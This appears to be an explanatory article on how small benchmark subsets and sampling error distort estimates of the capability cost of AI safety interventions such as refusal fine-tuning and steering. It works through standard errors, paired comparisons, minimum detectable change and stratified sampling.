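# How small evaluation subsets distort estimates of what AI safety interventions cost

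## How the capability cost of a safety intervention is measured

Making a language model safer can make it worse at other tasks. To find out how much worse, developers usually run the same capability test before and after the change, then subtract one score from the other.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a 30-question mathematics test, with 12 correct answers. Its developer then fine-tunes it to refuse harmful requests by training it further on a small set of example refusals, and its score drops to 30%, with 9 correct answers. The developer records a cost of ten percentage points, which is a difference of three questions. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same two scores for a model on a 2024 mathematics competition.

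A safety intervention is any change to a model, or to how it runs, that is meant to make its behaviour safer. One example is fine-tuning the model on refusals. Another is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it generates text, without changing its weights. A safety prompt puts standing instructions before the user's text and requires no training. Utility is how well the model does useful work, and researchers mostly measure it by accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The safety cost is the utility lost because of the intervention.

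This loss is usually called a tax. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, the earliest known use of that term is in a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page uses the term broadly, to include extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers wrote that the size of the tax matters because developers might not adopt a technique with a high one. Huang and colleagues later used "safety tax" for the trade-off they saw in reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering.

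Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, put the performance part into a formula. Let J be the average score a model would earn over all questions of some kind, and over all the answers it might write to each of them. With θ₀ for the model before the intervention and θ for the model after it:

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

safety tax = max(0, −Δ)

A negative Δ is a loss, and the tax is the size of that loss. (Some researchers subtract the other way round. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, take before minus after, so their positive numbers are losses.)

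A benchmark run can only estimate J, using a limited number of questions and usually one answer to each. When these estimates are noisy, the max in the second line biases the measured tax upward. Suppose an intervention has no effect on J, and the measured change is equally likely to be +3 or −3 points. The average change is zero, but the average tax is 1.5 points, because the formula turns every apparent gain into a zero and keeps every apparent loss.

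Safety interventions sometimes improve capability. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic researchers ran two Python coding tests with and without a safety prompt. Their smaller models did worse with the prompt, and their two largest did noticeably better. This is hard to reconcile with the definition adopted in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which says that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". Whether performance falls has to be measured, and it is better to report the signed change Δ, which can show a gain or a loss.

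### The benchmarks that recur

Six benchmarks appear repeatedly in this literature. They differ greatly in size, so a single question changes the score much more on some than on others.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | One question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 school, university and professional subjects; four options | 14,042 | 0.007 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder successor to MMLU in 14 categories; up to ten options | 12,032 | 0.008 points |
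| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | 1,319 | 0.08 points |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 500 | 0.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry; four options | 198 | 0.5 points |
| AIME | US competition papers; whole-number answers from 0 to 999 | 30 a year | 3.3 points |

The three questions that lowered the AIME score by ten points would lower a GSM8K score by about 0.2 points. Studies often average across several such benchmarks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, averages GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro into one reasoning score. If each benchmark gets equal weight, a question on the shortest test affects the average far more than one on the longest.

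### From a question to a score

The measurement has seven steps: choose the questions, write the prompt, generate text, extract the answer, mark it, average the marks, and subtract. An invented question will illustrate them: *A baker sells 48 loaves a day at $3.50 each and spends $60 a day on flour. How much money does she have left after 5 days?* The answer is 540.

Researchers often run only a subset of a benchmark's questions, and the score depends partly on which questions are included. A model that is good at price questions but poor at percentage questions will score lower on a subset that happens to contain many percentage questions. Using the same subset before and after the intervention removes some of this luck. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of steering, drew 2,000 MMLU questions at random once and used them for every model and steering condition.

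The question is then placed in a prompt. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question. In a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, the examples also include the working, so that the model writes out its own working before it answers. For the baker question, the prompt might begin with two other shop problems, each solved line by line and ending in "The answer is" and a number.

The wording and layout of a prompt can greatly change a model's benchmark score. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested an older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on an easy science benchmark in two common prompt formats. It scored 72.4% in one and 26.5% in the other, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. From the model's outputs, they concluded that it was failing to follow the task and the answer format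 in the low-scoring version.

The effect of a safety prompt is hard to separate from the effect of prompt format, because the intervention is itself a change of prompt. When the Anthropic researchers added their safety prompt, they also recast each test question as a conversation between a human and an assistant. Any difference in score therefore reflects the combined effect of the safety instructions and the new format.

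The model may write "48 × 3.50 = 168, 168 − 60 = 108, 108 × 5 = 540". If the software picks each word partly at random, a second run may make a multiplication error and end at 530. Always choosing the most likely next word removes most of this variation. Evaluators also limit the length of the response, which Bhandari and Wade set at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A model that becomes wordier after an intervention can reach such a limit before it gets to 540, and be marked wrong even though its arithmetic is correct.

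For multiple-choice tests, many researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options instead of having it write an answer. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it can hide a loss of capability. Bhandari and Wade steered their models by adding a vector at the latest token each time the model produced a new one. This adds the vector hundreds of times during a long written solution, but only once for an MMLU question scored in a single pass. Their MMLU accuracy stayed flat however strongly they steered. When they applied the vector at every position in the text, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%, so the test was capable of detecting damage. They rightly switched to written GSM8K solutions as their main measure.

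A program then has to find the answer in the text. Suppose the solution ends, "so she has $540 left after 5 days." A rule that takes the last number will pick out 5 instead of 540. Bhandari and Wade had to rescore their GSM8K results after finding a similar error in their parser.

The researcher compares the extracted string with the answer key, and a strict comparison may reject a correct answer because it is written as "540.00". The researcher must also decide how to score outputs with no extracted answer. Bhandari and Wade count them as wrong and report the failure rate separately, so readers can see how much of a drop in the score could come from missing answers.

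The official MMLU script averages accuracy over all questions, while some researchers average within each of the 57 subjects and then across subjects. Professional law has 1,534 questions and abstract algebra has 100, so the second method gives an algebra question about fifteen times the weight of a law question. Biderman and colleagues estimate that the choice of method changes the score by several points. Readers often cannot tell which method a study used. For example, *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a study of selective refusal, reports mean accuracy "averaged across all 57 subjects", which could describe either method.

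The difference between the "before" and "after" scores is reliable only to the extent that both runs use the same test set-up. A developer who measures the "after" score but copies the "before" score from the model's original technical report is comparing two test set-ups as well as two models. Biderman and colleagues cite a comparison in which three implementations of MMLU gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently.

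### Why researchers run subsets

The most obvious reason for testing on a small subset is money. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a study of safety training, used five of MMLU's 57 subjects because its researchers judged the full benchmark too expensive and too slow. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) used the first five questions of each MMLU subject and the first ten of each MMLU-Pro category, for totals of 285 and 140 questions. Even then, its researchers could afford to test only three of their nine steering tasks. Biderman and colleagues point out that the fees for running large test suites on commercial models burden independent researchers most, though their results would be the most credible.

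Steering studies also have many versions to test. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models towards or away from seven behaviours at eight strengths besides zero, making 224 steered versions, to find which settings kept the loss on each capability benchmark within 1, 3 or 5 points. Raj used 1,500 MMLU questions per version for the selection, which required 336,000 answers in all; the full benchmark would have required over three million. Raj had already fixed one layer of the network per behaviour without considering capability, and testing every candidate layer would have multiplied the number of answers again. Bhandari and Wade limited their testing differently, using 200 GSM8K questions per measurement and measuring only at zero and near the steering strength that interested them.

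Reasoning models raise the price of each answer. Huang and colleagues give an example in which their model writes more than 700 words of reasoning about a question of Spanish vocabulary. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per question, which is modest for hard mathematics, one pass through MMLU takes about 56 million tokens, against 1.1 million for a 285-question subset. If a million tokens cost $5, testing each version of the model costs roughly $280 on the full benchmark or $6 on the subset. A study on the scale of Raj's would cost about $63,000 with the full benchmark or $1,300 with the subset.

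Cutting a benchmark down is also easy. The evaluation toolkit that Biderman and colleagues maintain has a `--limit` setting that runs only a small number of questions. They describe it as a tool for dry runs and prototyping.

### Random and systematic error

The errors in these steps behave differently as a test grows. Random error pushes the score up on one occasion and down on another. Which questions landed in the subset is a matter of chance, and so is a slip in the baker's multiplication. With more questions the pushes tend to cancel, and four times as many questions roughly halve the error. (Chance also enters when developers train the model. More questions do nothing about that, and only repeating the training will show how large it is.)

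Systematic error shifts a score in the same direction every time, so adding questions does not remove it. For example, a parser that misreads one style of answer will keep misreading it however many questions are added. A tight length limit causes the same kind of error, as does using five hand-picked subjects to represent all 57.

Some systematic errors cancel when the scores before and after an intervention are subtracted. If the answer key is wrong on a question, a model that answers it correctly both times loses the mark both times, and the difference is unaffected. The dangerous errors are those the intervention introduces, because they don't cancel. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% before and after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model ends one answer in twenty with a remark that stops the parser from reading the answer. If those answers are correct as often as the rest, the measured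 score falls to 76%. On a 50-question subset, the false drop is two questions, which a careful reader would attribute to chance. On the full MMLU, it is about 560 questions, far too many to attribute to chance, so the same reader would believe the drop was real.

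## Sampling error in small question sets

Suppose a model would answer 66% of all grade-school arithmetic questions correctly. A test of 100 such questions will rarely give exactly 66%. Two evaluators who drew different questions might measure 70% and 61% without either making a mistake. If the questions are independent of each other, the typical size of this sampling error depends only on the model's accuracy and the number of questions.

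### The error in one score

Give each question a mark of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the model's true accuracy, which is also its average mark. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with probability p. A wrong answer lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance from the average, which statisticians call the variance, is

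p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n. Taking the square root then gives an error on the same scale as the score:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators don't know the true accuracy, p, so they use the measured accuracy to calculate the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error in brackets beneath every benchmark score.

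At 66% accuracy, p(1 − p) is 0.2244, so with 100 questions the standard error is √(0.2244/100), or 4.7 points. About two thirds of measured scores fall within one standard error of the true accuracy. About 95% fall within 1.96 standard errors, so the usual 95% confidence interval is the measured score plus or minus that amount. If many evaluators each drew new questions and computed this interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

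| Questions | Example | One question is worth | Standard error | 95% interval around 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One year of AIME | 3.3 points | 8.6 points | 49.0% to 83.0% |
| 56 | Four from each MMLU-Pro category | 1.8 points | 6.3 points | 53.6% to 78.4% |
| 100 | A round-number subset | 1.0 point | 4.7 points | 56.7% to 75.3% |
| 171 | Three from each MMLU subject | 0.6 points | 3.6 points | 58.9% to 73.1% |
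| 500 | MATH500 | 0.2 points | 2.1 points | 61.8% to 70.2% |
| 1,319 | GSM8K | 0.08 points | 1.3 points | 63.4% to 68.6% |
| 12,032 | MMLU-Pro | 0.008 points | 0.4 points | 65.2% to 66.8% |

(The table treats every set as a simple random draw. Drawing separately from each category changes the error somewhat.)

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so MMLU-Pro, which has 70 times as many questions as the 171-question subset, has an error only about eight times smaller. Accuracy affects the standard error much less. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points at 50% accuracy and still 3.0 points at 90%.

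### The error in a difference

Both of the scores behind a safety cost have errors. If the "before" and "after" runs use different questions, the errors are independent and their variances add:

unpaired standard error = √(SE²before + SE²after)

For two independent runs of 171 questions, each scoring about 66%, the standard error of the difference is 5.1 points. A reader who has only the two published totals must use the formula for independent runs, even if both runs used the same questions.

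With the question-by-question marks, an evaluator can do better. A hard question tends to pull both scores down, so much of the luck of the draw cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Imagine that a model answers the same 171 questions before and after fine-tuning, with these results:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 99 | 14 |
| **Wrong before** | 8 | 50 |

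The score falls from 113 right answers to 107, a loss of 3.5 points. On 149 of the questions the verdict stayed the same, and those questions contribute nothing to the difference. All the information about direction is in the 22 verdicts that changed. Write ℓ for the share of questions lost (14 of 171) and g for the share gained (8 of 171). The change in score is g − ℓ, and

paired standard error = √((g + ℓ − (g − ℓ)²)/n)

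The squared term is usually tiny, so the variance is close to g + ℓ, the share of verdicts that changed. Here the paired standard error is 2.7 points, and the 95% interval for the change runs from −8.9 to +1.8 points. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 5.2 points and an interval from −13.7 to +6.6. Pairing almost halves the standard error without adding questions, but this imaginary developer still cannot tell whether the model got worse.

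Miller writes the same result in terms of r, the correlation between the two sets of marks:

paired standard error = √(SE²before + SE²after − 2r × SEbefore × SEafter)

In the example r is 0.72. If r were zero, pairing would gain nothing.

Another test needs only the changed verdicts. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a method that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. If the model's true accuracy has not changed, each changed verdict is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test calculates how likely a result at least as bad as the model's would then be. Here 14 of the 22 changed verdicts were losses. A fair coin gives 14 or more heads in 22 tosses about 14% of the time, so the fall from 113 to 107 is unremarkable.

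The same reasoning applies to the model that went from 12 right answers to 9 on a 30-question AIME paper. The totals don't show how many answers changed between right and wrong, but the strongest possible evidence of harm would be three losses and no gains. If losses and gains were equally likely, three changes would all be losses one time in eight. A ten-point drop on that paper alone therefore could not be significant at the usual 5% level, whichever questions the model lost.

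Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks, as a rule of thumb, the paired variance, which depends on how many verdicts change, is close to p(1 − p). The standard error of a paired difference is then about the same as that of a single score, so the table above applies to both. On HumanEval, a 164-question coding test, a difference between two models scoring near 50% must reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, and about 8 points with it.

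Wang explains the rule with a simple model of question difficulty, in which two equally good models each have probability u of answering a given question correctly, and answer independently. The probability that exactly one is right is 2u(1 − u), which is close to zero for questions that both nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong. Wang found that u varies across questions roughly as a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most questions are either very easy or very hard for a model. Averaging 2u(1 − u) over that distribution gives exactly p(1 − p). At 66% accuracy, the two models would disagree on about 22% of questions, compared with 45% if questions that were hard for one were no more likely to be hard for the other. The rule breaks down on multiple-choice tests when models are near chance level, because different models' guesses are mostly unrelated, so the variance moves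 back towards the unpaired value.

Most of Wang's pairs are different models, though. A safety intervention produces a modified copy of one model, which should make many of the same mistakes as the original, so fewer verdicts may change. The best evidence comes from compression, where developers store a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Kübler and colleagues tested compressed versions of three models with accuracies between 42% and 57%, where Wang's rule predicts changes on about a quarter of questions. Between 3% and 13% of verdicts changed for all but one version, where 53% changed, apparently because of a software bug. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons from public records and found that a median of 12% of verdicts changed, with 14% on MMLU and 7.7% on GSM8K.

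These numbers are encouraging, but relying on them would be rash. In a quarter of Singh's MMLU comparisons, more than 25.9% of verdicts changed, which exceeds 25%, the highest value p(1 − p) can take. Safety interventions, unlike compression, are also meant to change a model's behaviour. And the advantage can disappear if the software picks words at random. Kübler and colleagues deliberately added enough randomness to one model's answers on MMLU-Pro to change about 20% of its verdicts without modifying the model. Until someone has counted the changed verdicts for a particular intervention, p(1 − p) is a sensible planning figure.

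Whoever ran the test can easily count the changed verdicts, but usually nobody else can. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with question-by-question results for the relevant tasks. Total scores alone can be quite misleading about how much a model has changed. In 128 of the 145 comparisons in Singh's collection where the two scores were identical, some verdicts had still changed.

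### The smallest change a test can find

An evaluator planning a test needs to know how small a loss the test could detect. The minimum detectable change is conventionally the smallest true change that a test has an 80% chance of finding significant, given a 5% false alarm rate when nothing has changed.

Take 171 questions at 66% accuracy, with the paired variance at p(1 − p), so that the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points. To be significant at the 5% level, a measured change must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 7.1 points. A true loss of exactly 7.1 points would not be good enough, since bad luck would push the measurement below the threshold about half the time. For the measurement to clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true loss has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it:

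minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference

A test with three questions per MMLU subject can reliably detect only losses of about 10.1 points or more, which would be severe for most products.

Turning the formula round gives the number of questions needed to find a change δ, where v is the paired variance and δ is a fraction (0.02 for two points):

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

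Detecting a two-point loss at 66% accuracy requires 7.85 × 0.2244/0.0004, or about 4,400 questions. Halving the loss to one point quadruples the number.

| Share of verdicts that change | To find a 1-point loss | 2-point loss | 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (unpaired, at 66% accuracy) | 35,200 | 8,800 | 1,410 |
| 22% (Wang's rule, at 66% accuracy) | 17,600 | 4,400 | 700 |
| 14% (Singh's median for MMLU) | 11,000 | 2,750 | 440 |
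| 7.7% (Singh's median for GSM8K) | 6,000 | 1,500 | 240 |

Even in the most favourable row, the whole of GSM8K is slightly too short to find a two-point loss reliably.

A researcher who tests only for losses, as Kübler and colleagues do, can use a lower threshold of 1.64 standard errors. This reduces the required number of questions from 4,400 to about 3,500. The choice is reasonable if the researcher makes it in advance, but it means they can't report a gain as significant.

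The table shows several shares because the number of questions needed to assess a given loss varies. Kübler and colleagues point out that, for a 0.2-point loss, the number depends on how many verdicts change, which an evaluator does not know before running anything. For the same net loss, a model with more changed verdicts is harder to assess, because the extra losses and gains cancel in the score but add noise. A small pilot run can give a rough estimate of how many verdicts will change.

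Very small losses are detectable with enough data. Kübler and colleagues found a statistically significant drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they had 20,282 questions and only 4.2% of verdicts had changed.

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, on the strength of an example in which 969 are enough to find a three-point difference. That example is too optimistic for most measurements of safety cost. It scores each question by the probability the model gives to the right answer, which removes the luck in answering. With right-or-wrong marks at 66% accuracy and Wang's rule, a three-point change needs about 2,000 questions. (The example also contains a slip that works the other way. Its stated assumptions give a variance of 1/12, where Miller has 1/9, so about 730 questions would do.)

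Some benchmark designers do this arithmetic before choosing a size. *Music I Care About* (2026), which tests how well models perceive music, chose 300 questions as enough to detect a six-point difference. At that size, every gap of 3.5 points or more between its models was significant. A gap smaller than the minimum detectable change can still turn out to be significant, but an evaluator can't rely on that happening.

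An underpowered test will usually miss a small loss, and will exaggerate the loss when it does detect one. Suppose an intervention lowers a model's true score by two points, and a developer tests it on the 171-question subset. The developer has about an 8% chance of getting a significant result and a 29% chance of seeing the model appear to improve. To be significant, a measured loss must be at least 7.1 points, more than three times the true loss.

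Sampling error also produces apparent losses where there are none. If the intervention has no effect, the same subset will still show a loss of five points or more about one time in twelve. A developer who tries a dozen harmless settings should expect about one of them to show a loss that large.

### Questions that come in groups

This arithmetic assumes that questions are drawn independently, which isn't true of many benchmarks. In DROP, a reading-comprehension test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several questions about it, so the tenth question adds less information than the first.

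Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. For each question it takes the deviation, meaning the mark minus the average mark. It then multiplies the deviations for every pair of questions within the same group and adds up the products:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of the products)

If the marks within a group are unrelated, the products cancel and the formula gives the ordinary standard error. The formula counts a whole group as one question if all the questions in it get the same mark.

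Miller computed both clustered and ordinary standard errors with Anthropic models. On DROP, the clustered error was 1.34 points, 3.05 times the ordinary error of 0.44. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, whose 2,500 questions are 250 arithmetic problems each translated into several languages. It was only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test, which has 3,498 questions in 1,045 groups. Because standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP's 9,622 questions give about the same precision as 1,030 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 about the same as 700.

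Those factors are for single scores. The factor for a safety cost should be calculated from the change in each question's mark, and it could be smaller or larger. Pairing removes the part of the grouping that comes from passages being hard for both versions of the model. But if fine-tuning damages a model's Swahili and leaves its English alone, the losses will be grouped by language.

How an evaluator picks the subset also matters. A hundred DROP questions drawn at random will mostly come from different passages, so grouping by passage will have little effect. But if the file lists questions passage by passage, the first hundred will come from only about six.

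### When the normal approximation fails

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent marks tend towards. It can fit poorly when there are few marks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured the consequences by simulation. They drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%, generated 80,000 artificial test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and it did worse on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which evaluators compute by repeatedly resampling their own data, were also too narrow.

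They recommend two other ways to compute an interval for a single score. The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve, but it computes the standard error from each possible true accuracy p instead of from the measured accuracy. It includes every p for which the measured score is within 1.96 standard errors of p. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Updating on the results gives a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number of right answers and 1 + the number of wrong answers, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

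On a 30-question test, the usual interval and the Wilson interval compare as follows:

| Right answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | 49.8% to 83.5% | 48.8% to 80.8% |
| 29 of 30 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

The choice of method hardly matters for scores in the middle of the range, but it matters a great deal near the top, where strong models often score on easy benchmarks. A perfect score on 30 questions gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never makes a mistake.

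The paired formula has the same flaw, which directly affects estimates of safety costs. If a developer runs 30 questions before and after an intervention and no verdict changes, the estimated cost is zero with a standard error of zero. The true cost could still be several points, because even if the intervention changed the verdict on 9% of all such questions, a set of 30 would include none of them about 6% of the time.

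For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation that allows for the correlation between the two models' scores. In their simulations, the ordinary paired interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the models were equally good, but the Bayesian interval was more reliable when they differed. That difference matters to a developer whose intervention has reduced the model's performance.

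They advise against using the usual interval below "a few hundred" questions, but don't name a cut-off because it depends on the data. Wang treats the approximation as sound above 100 questions. For scores in the middle of the range, this seems fair, because the difference between 92.5% and 95% coverage is small compared with the effect of ignoring how questions are grouped or of having too few questions. But the better intervals take only one line of code, so there is little reason to use the usual one.

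### Which accuracy the score estimates

The standard error estimates how much a score would vary if an evaluator drew a different set of questions. Some researchers object that there is no other set to draw. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond were not drawn at random from a larger set, and a developer who runs them all has run the whole benchmark.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If an evaluator runs every question, the only error left in estimating benchmark accuracy comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because they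 must also account for the choice of questions. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Miller takes the second view and supposes that a benchmark's questions come from an infinite, unseen "super-population". This is a convenient fiction, because competition problems and exam questions are written by particular people with particular tastes, and no list exists from which anyone could have sampled them. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) avoids the fiction by estimating accuracy on a fixed bank of questions, without assuming that they are independent draws from any population. Its guarantees therefore apply only to the questions in that bank.

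Wang gives a practical argument for measuring generalized accuracy. Accuracy on a specific set of questions is what counts in a driving-theory test with a published question list, or when the questions are important open problems that someone wants solved. Otherwise, people run a benchmark to learn about an underlying ability. This argument is persuasive for safety interventions, because a developer who asks whether refusal training has damaged a model's arithmetic wants to know about the sums that users will bring, and hardly any of those are in GSM8K. Sun and colleagues' definition of safety tax also refers to generalized accuracy, since it averages over all questions of some kind.

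A subset of a benchmark sits between the two cases. There is a real, finite list from which the evaluator really did draw at random, so sampling error exists on either view. If the benchmark has N questions and the subset has n, and the model answers each question the same way every time, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

The second factor shrinks to zero as the subset approaches the whole benchmark. For 171 of MMLU's 14,042 questions it is 0.994, so the two views give nearly the same error. For 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions it is 0.92. It becomes important only when the subset is a large part of the benchmark, as with 100 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, where it is 0.70.

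The ten-point minimum detectable change therefore still applies to a developer who has tested 171 MMLU questions, even if they care only about MMLU. A developer who runs all 198 GPQA Diamond questions has a better case for ignoring sampling error. If a model whose answers don't vary between runs loses three points there, it has certainly got worse at those questions. It is much less clear that it has got worse at graduate-level science, because at 66% accuracy and under Wang's rule the standard error of that loss is 3.4 points.

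## Stratified and selected subsets

A developer who can run only 171 questions has alternatives to a simple random sample. One is to stratify, drawing separately from each category so that all are represented. Another is to use other models' past results to find a small set of questions that predicts the full score. Both can reduce the error in a single score, at least for ordinary models, but they do much less to reduce the error in the estimated cost of a safety intervention.

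### Drawing from every category

An evaluator who stratifies draws questions at random within each category, works out the model's accuracy in each one, and averages those accuracies, weighting each category by its share of the benchmark. Write Wₕ for the share of category h, pₕ for the model's true accuracy there, and nₕ for the number of questions drawn. Summing over the categories,

variance = Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

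In a simple random draw, some of the luck lies in the mix, such as getting too many law questions and too few on psychology. Stratifying fixes the mix, so that part of the luck disappears. The luck of which law questions come up remains. The total variance of the marks splits accordingly:

p(1 − p) = Σ Wₕpₕ(1 − pₕ) [within categories] + Σ Wₕ(pₕ − p)² [between categories]

If each category gets questions in proportion to its size, then

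stratified standard error = √((p(1 − p) − variance between categories)/n)

Steering researchers have used a subset of 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the 57 subjects. Suppose a model's accuracy is 65%, its subject accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the subjects are equal in size. The total variance is 0.2275, of which 0.15², or 0.0225, is between subjects. Compared with drawing all 171 questions at random, stratifying by subject lowers the standard error from 3.65 points to 3.46, about as much as adding 19 random questions would. For stratifying to halve the standard error, the subject accuracies would need a standard deviation of 41 points, with the model getting nearly everything right in some subjects and nearly everything wrong in others.

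Stratifying usually reduces the standard error even less when the estimate is of the change in score caused by a safety intervention. Pairing already removes the variance that arises because some subjects are hard for both versions of the model, so stratifying can remove only the variance from differences between subjects in how much the score changed. If the paired variance is p(1 − p), following Wang's rule of thumb, and the changes have a standard deviation of five points across subjects, stratifying lowers the standard error from 3.65 points to 3.63.

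Three questions per subject are too few to report separate scores for the 57 subjects. Each score can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, with a standard error of about 28 points. Under the same rule of thumb, an unchanged model would appear to fall by at least 33 points in about 14 subjects and by at least 67 points in about two, so a large drop in a single subject is not evidence that the model got worse.

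Much larger categories have the same problem. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, tested 42 models on 899 questions in 12 disciplines. Among the top ten models, the best and worst scores were 38 points apart in sociology but 10 points apart in science. Sociology has only 19 questions, and history and philosophy have 13 each. Jin and colleagues attribute part of the spread to chance and advise treating any result on fewer than 30 questions as suggestive, though a score on 30 questions still has a standard error of nearly nine points.

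*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) points out that a subset can estimate the overall score almost perfectly while estimating every capability badly, because errors in different capabilities can cancel. It recommends checking the average error per capability as well as the error in the overall score.

### Categories of unequal size

Professional law, MMLU's largest subject, has about fifteen times as many questions as abstract algebra, one of the smallest. Law makes up 10.9% of the benchmark but only 1.8% of a subset with three questions per subject. A plain average over that subset estimates the model's average accuracy across subjects, not the official score, and drawing more questions per subject does not close the gap between the two.

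The bias also doesn't always cancel when the developer subtracts the score before the intervention from the score after it. Suppose refusal training lowers a model's score on professional law by ten points and leaves its other scores unchanged. The official score falls by 1.1 points, but the expected fall in the plain average is 0.2 points. If the model instead loses ten points in five of the smallest subjects, the official score falls by 0.4 points and the plain average by 0.9.

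Multiplying each subject's accuracy by its true share of the benchmark before adding the results removes the bias. Each law answer then represents 511 questions and each algebra answer represents 33. The estimate becomes less precise because a few answers receive much of the total weight. With MMLU's actual subject sizes and the same variance within subjects as before, the standard error rises from 3.46 to about 4.8 points, roughly the same as for a simple random sample of 100 questions.

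Drawing in proportion from the start is better, with about 19 law questions and one on algebra. The plain average is then very nearly unbiased, and the standard error returns to about 3.5 points. A researcher who cares about the average subject can keep the equal design, but should compare the result only with other averages over subjects. In either case, the researcher has to draw questions at random within each subject rather than take the first few in the file.

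### Putting questions where the variance is

Proportional drawing isn't the best possible allocation when some categories are more variable than others. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best one in 1934. With Sₕ for the standard deviation of the marks in a category and cₕ for the cost of one question there, the variance for a given budget is smallest when

nₕ ∝ Wₕ × Sₕ/√cₕ

For right-or-wrong marks, Sₕ is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy, 0.4 at 80% and 0.1 at 99%. A category in which the model is almost always right therefore needs few questions, while categories with accuracy between 30% and 70% need nearly the same number relative to their size. In the MMLU example, allocating questions this way would reduce the standard error by perhaps another 1%.

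Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, apply the method to 207,843 questions for testing Chinese language models. The questions are divided into a grid of subject areas and abilities, with between 887 and 21,450 questions per cell. Since Sₕ isn't known in advance, the system first estimates it for each model from a pilot of 5% of each cell, then spends the remaining budget according to the formula. It stops testing a cell once the confidence interval is narrow enough, calculating the interval from a bound that holds for any distribution of marks. Under that bound, estimating accuracy to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 3,800 questions in the largest cell and about 740 in the smallest, so most of the saving comes from the large cells. Fang and colleagues report that the system cut the cost of testing 304 models from $69,000 to $20,700. For 50 models that they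 also tested on every question, the system's ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from the full set.

This is hard to copy on a small scale. A 5% pilot on MMLU would take about 700 questions, four times the whole 171-question subset. A pilot of three questions per subject would give misleading estimates of Sₕ. A model with 65% accuracy would get all three right or all three wrong in about a third of subjects, so the estimated Sₕ for those subjects would be zero and the formula would assign them no more questions.

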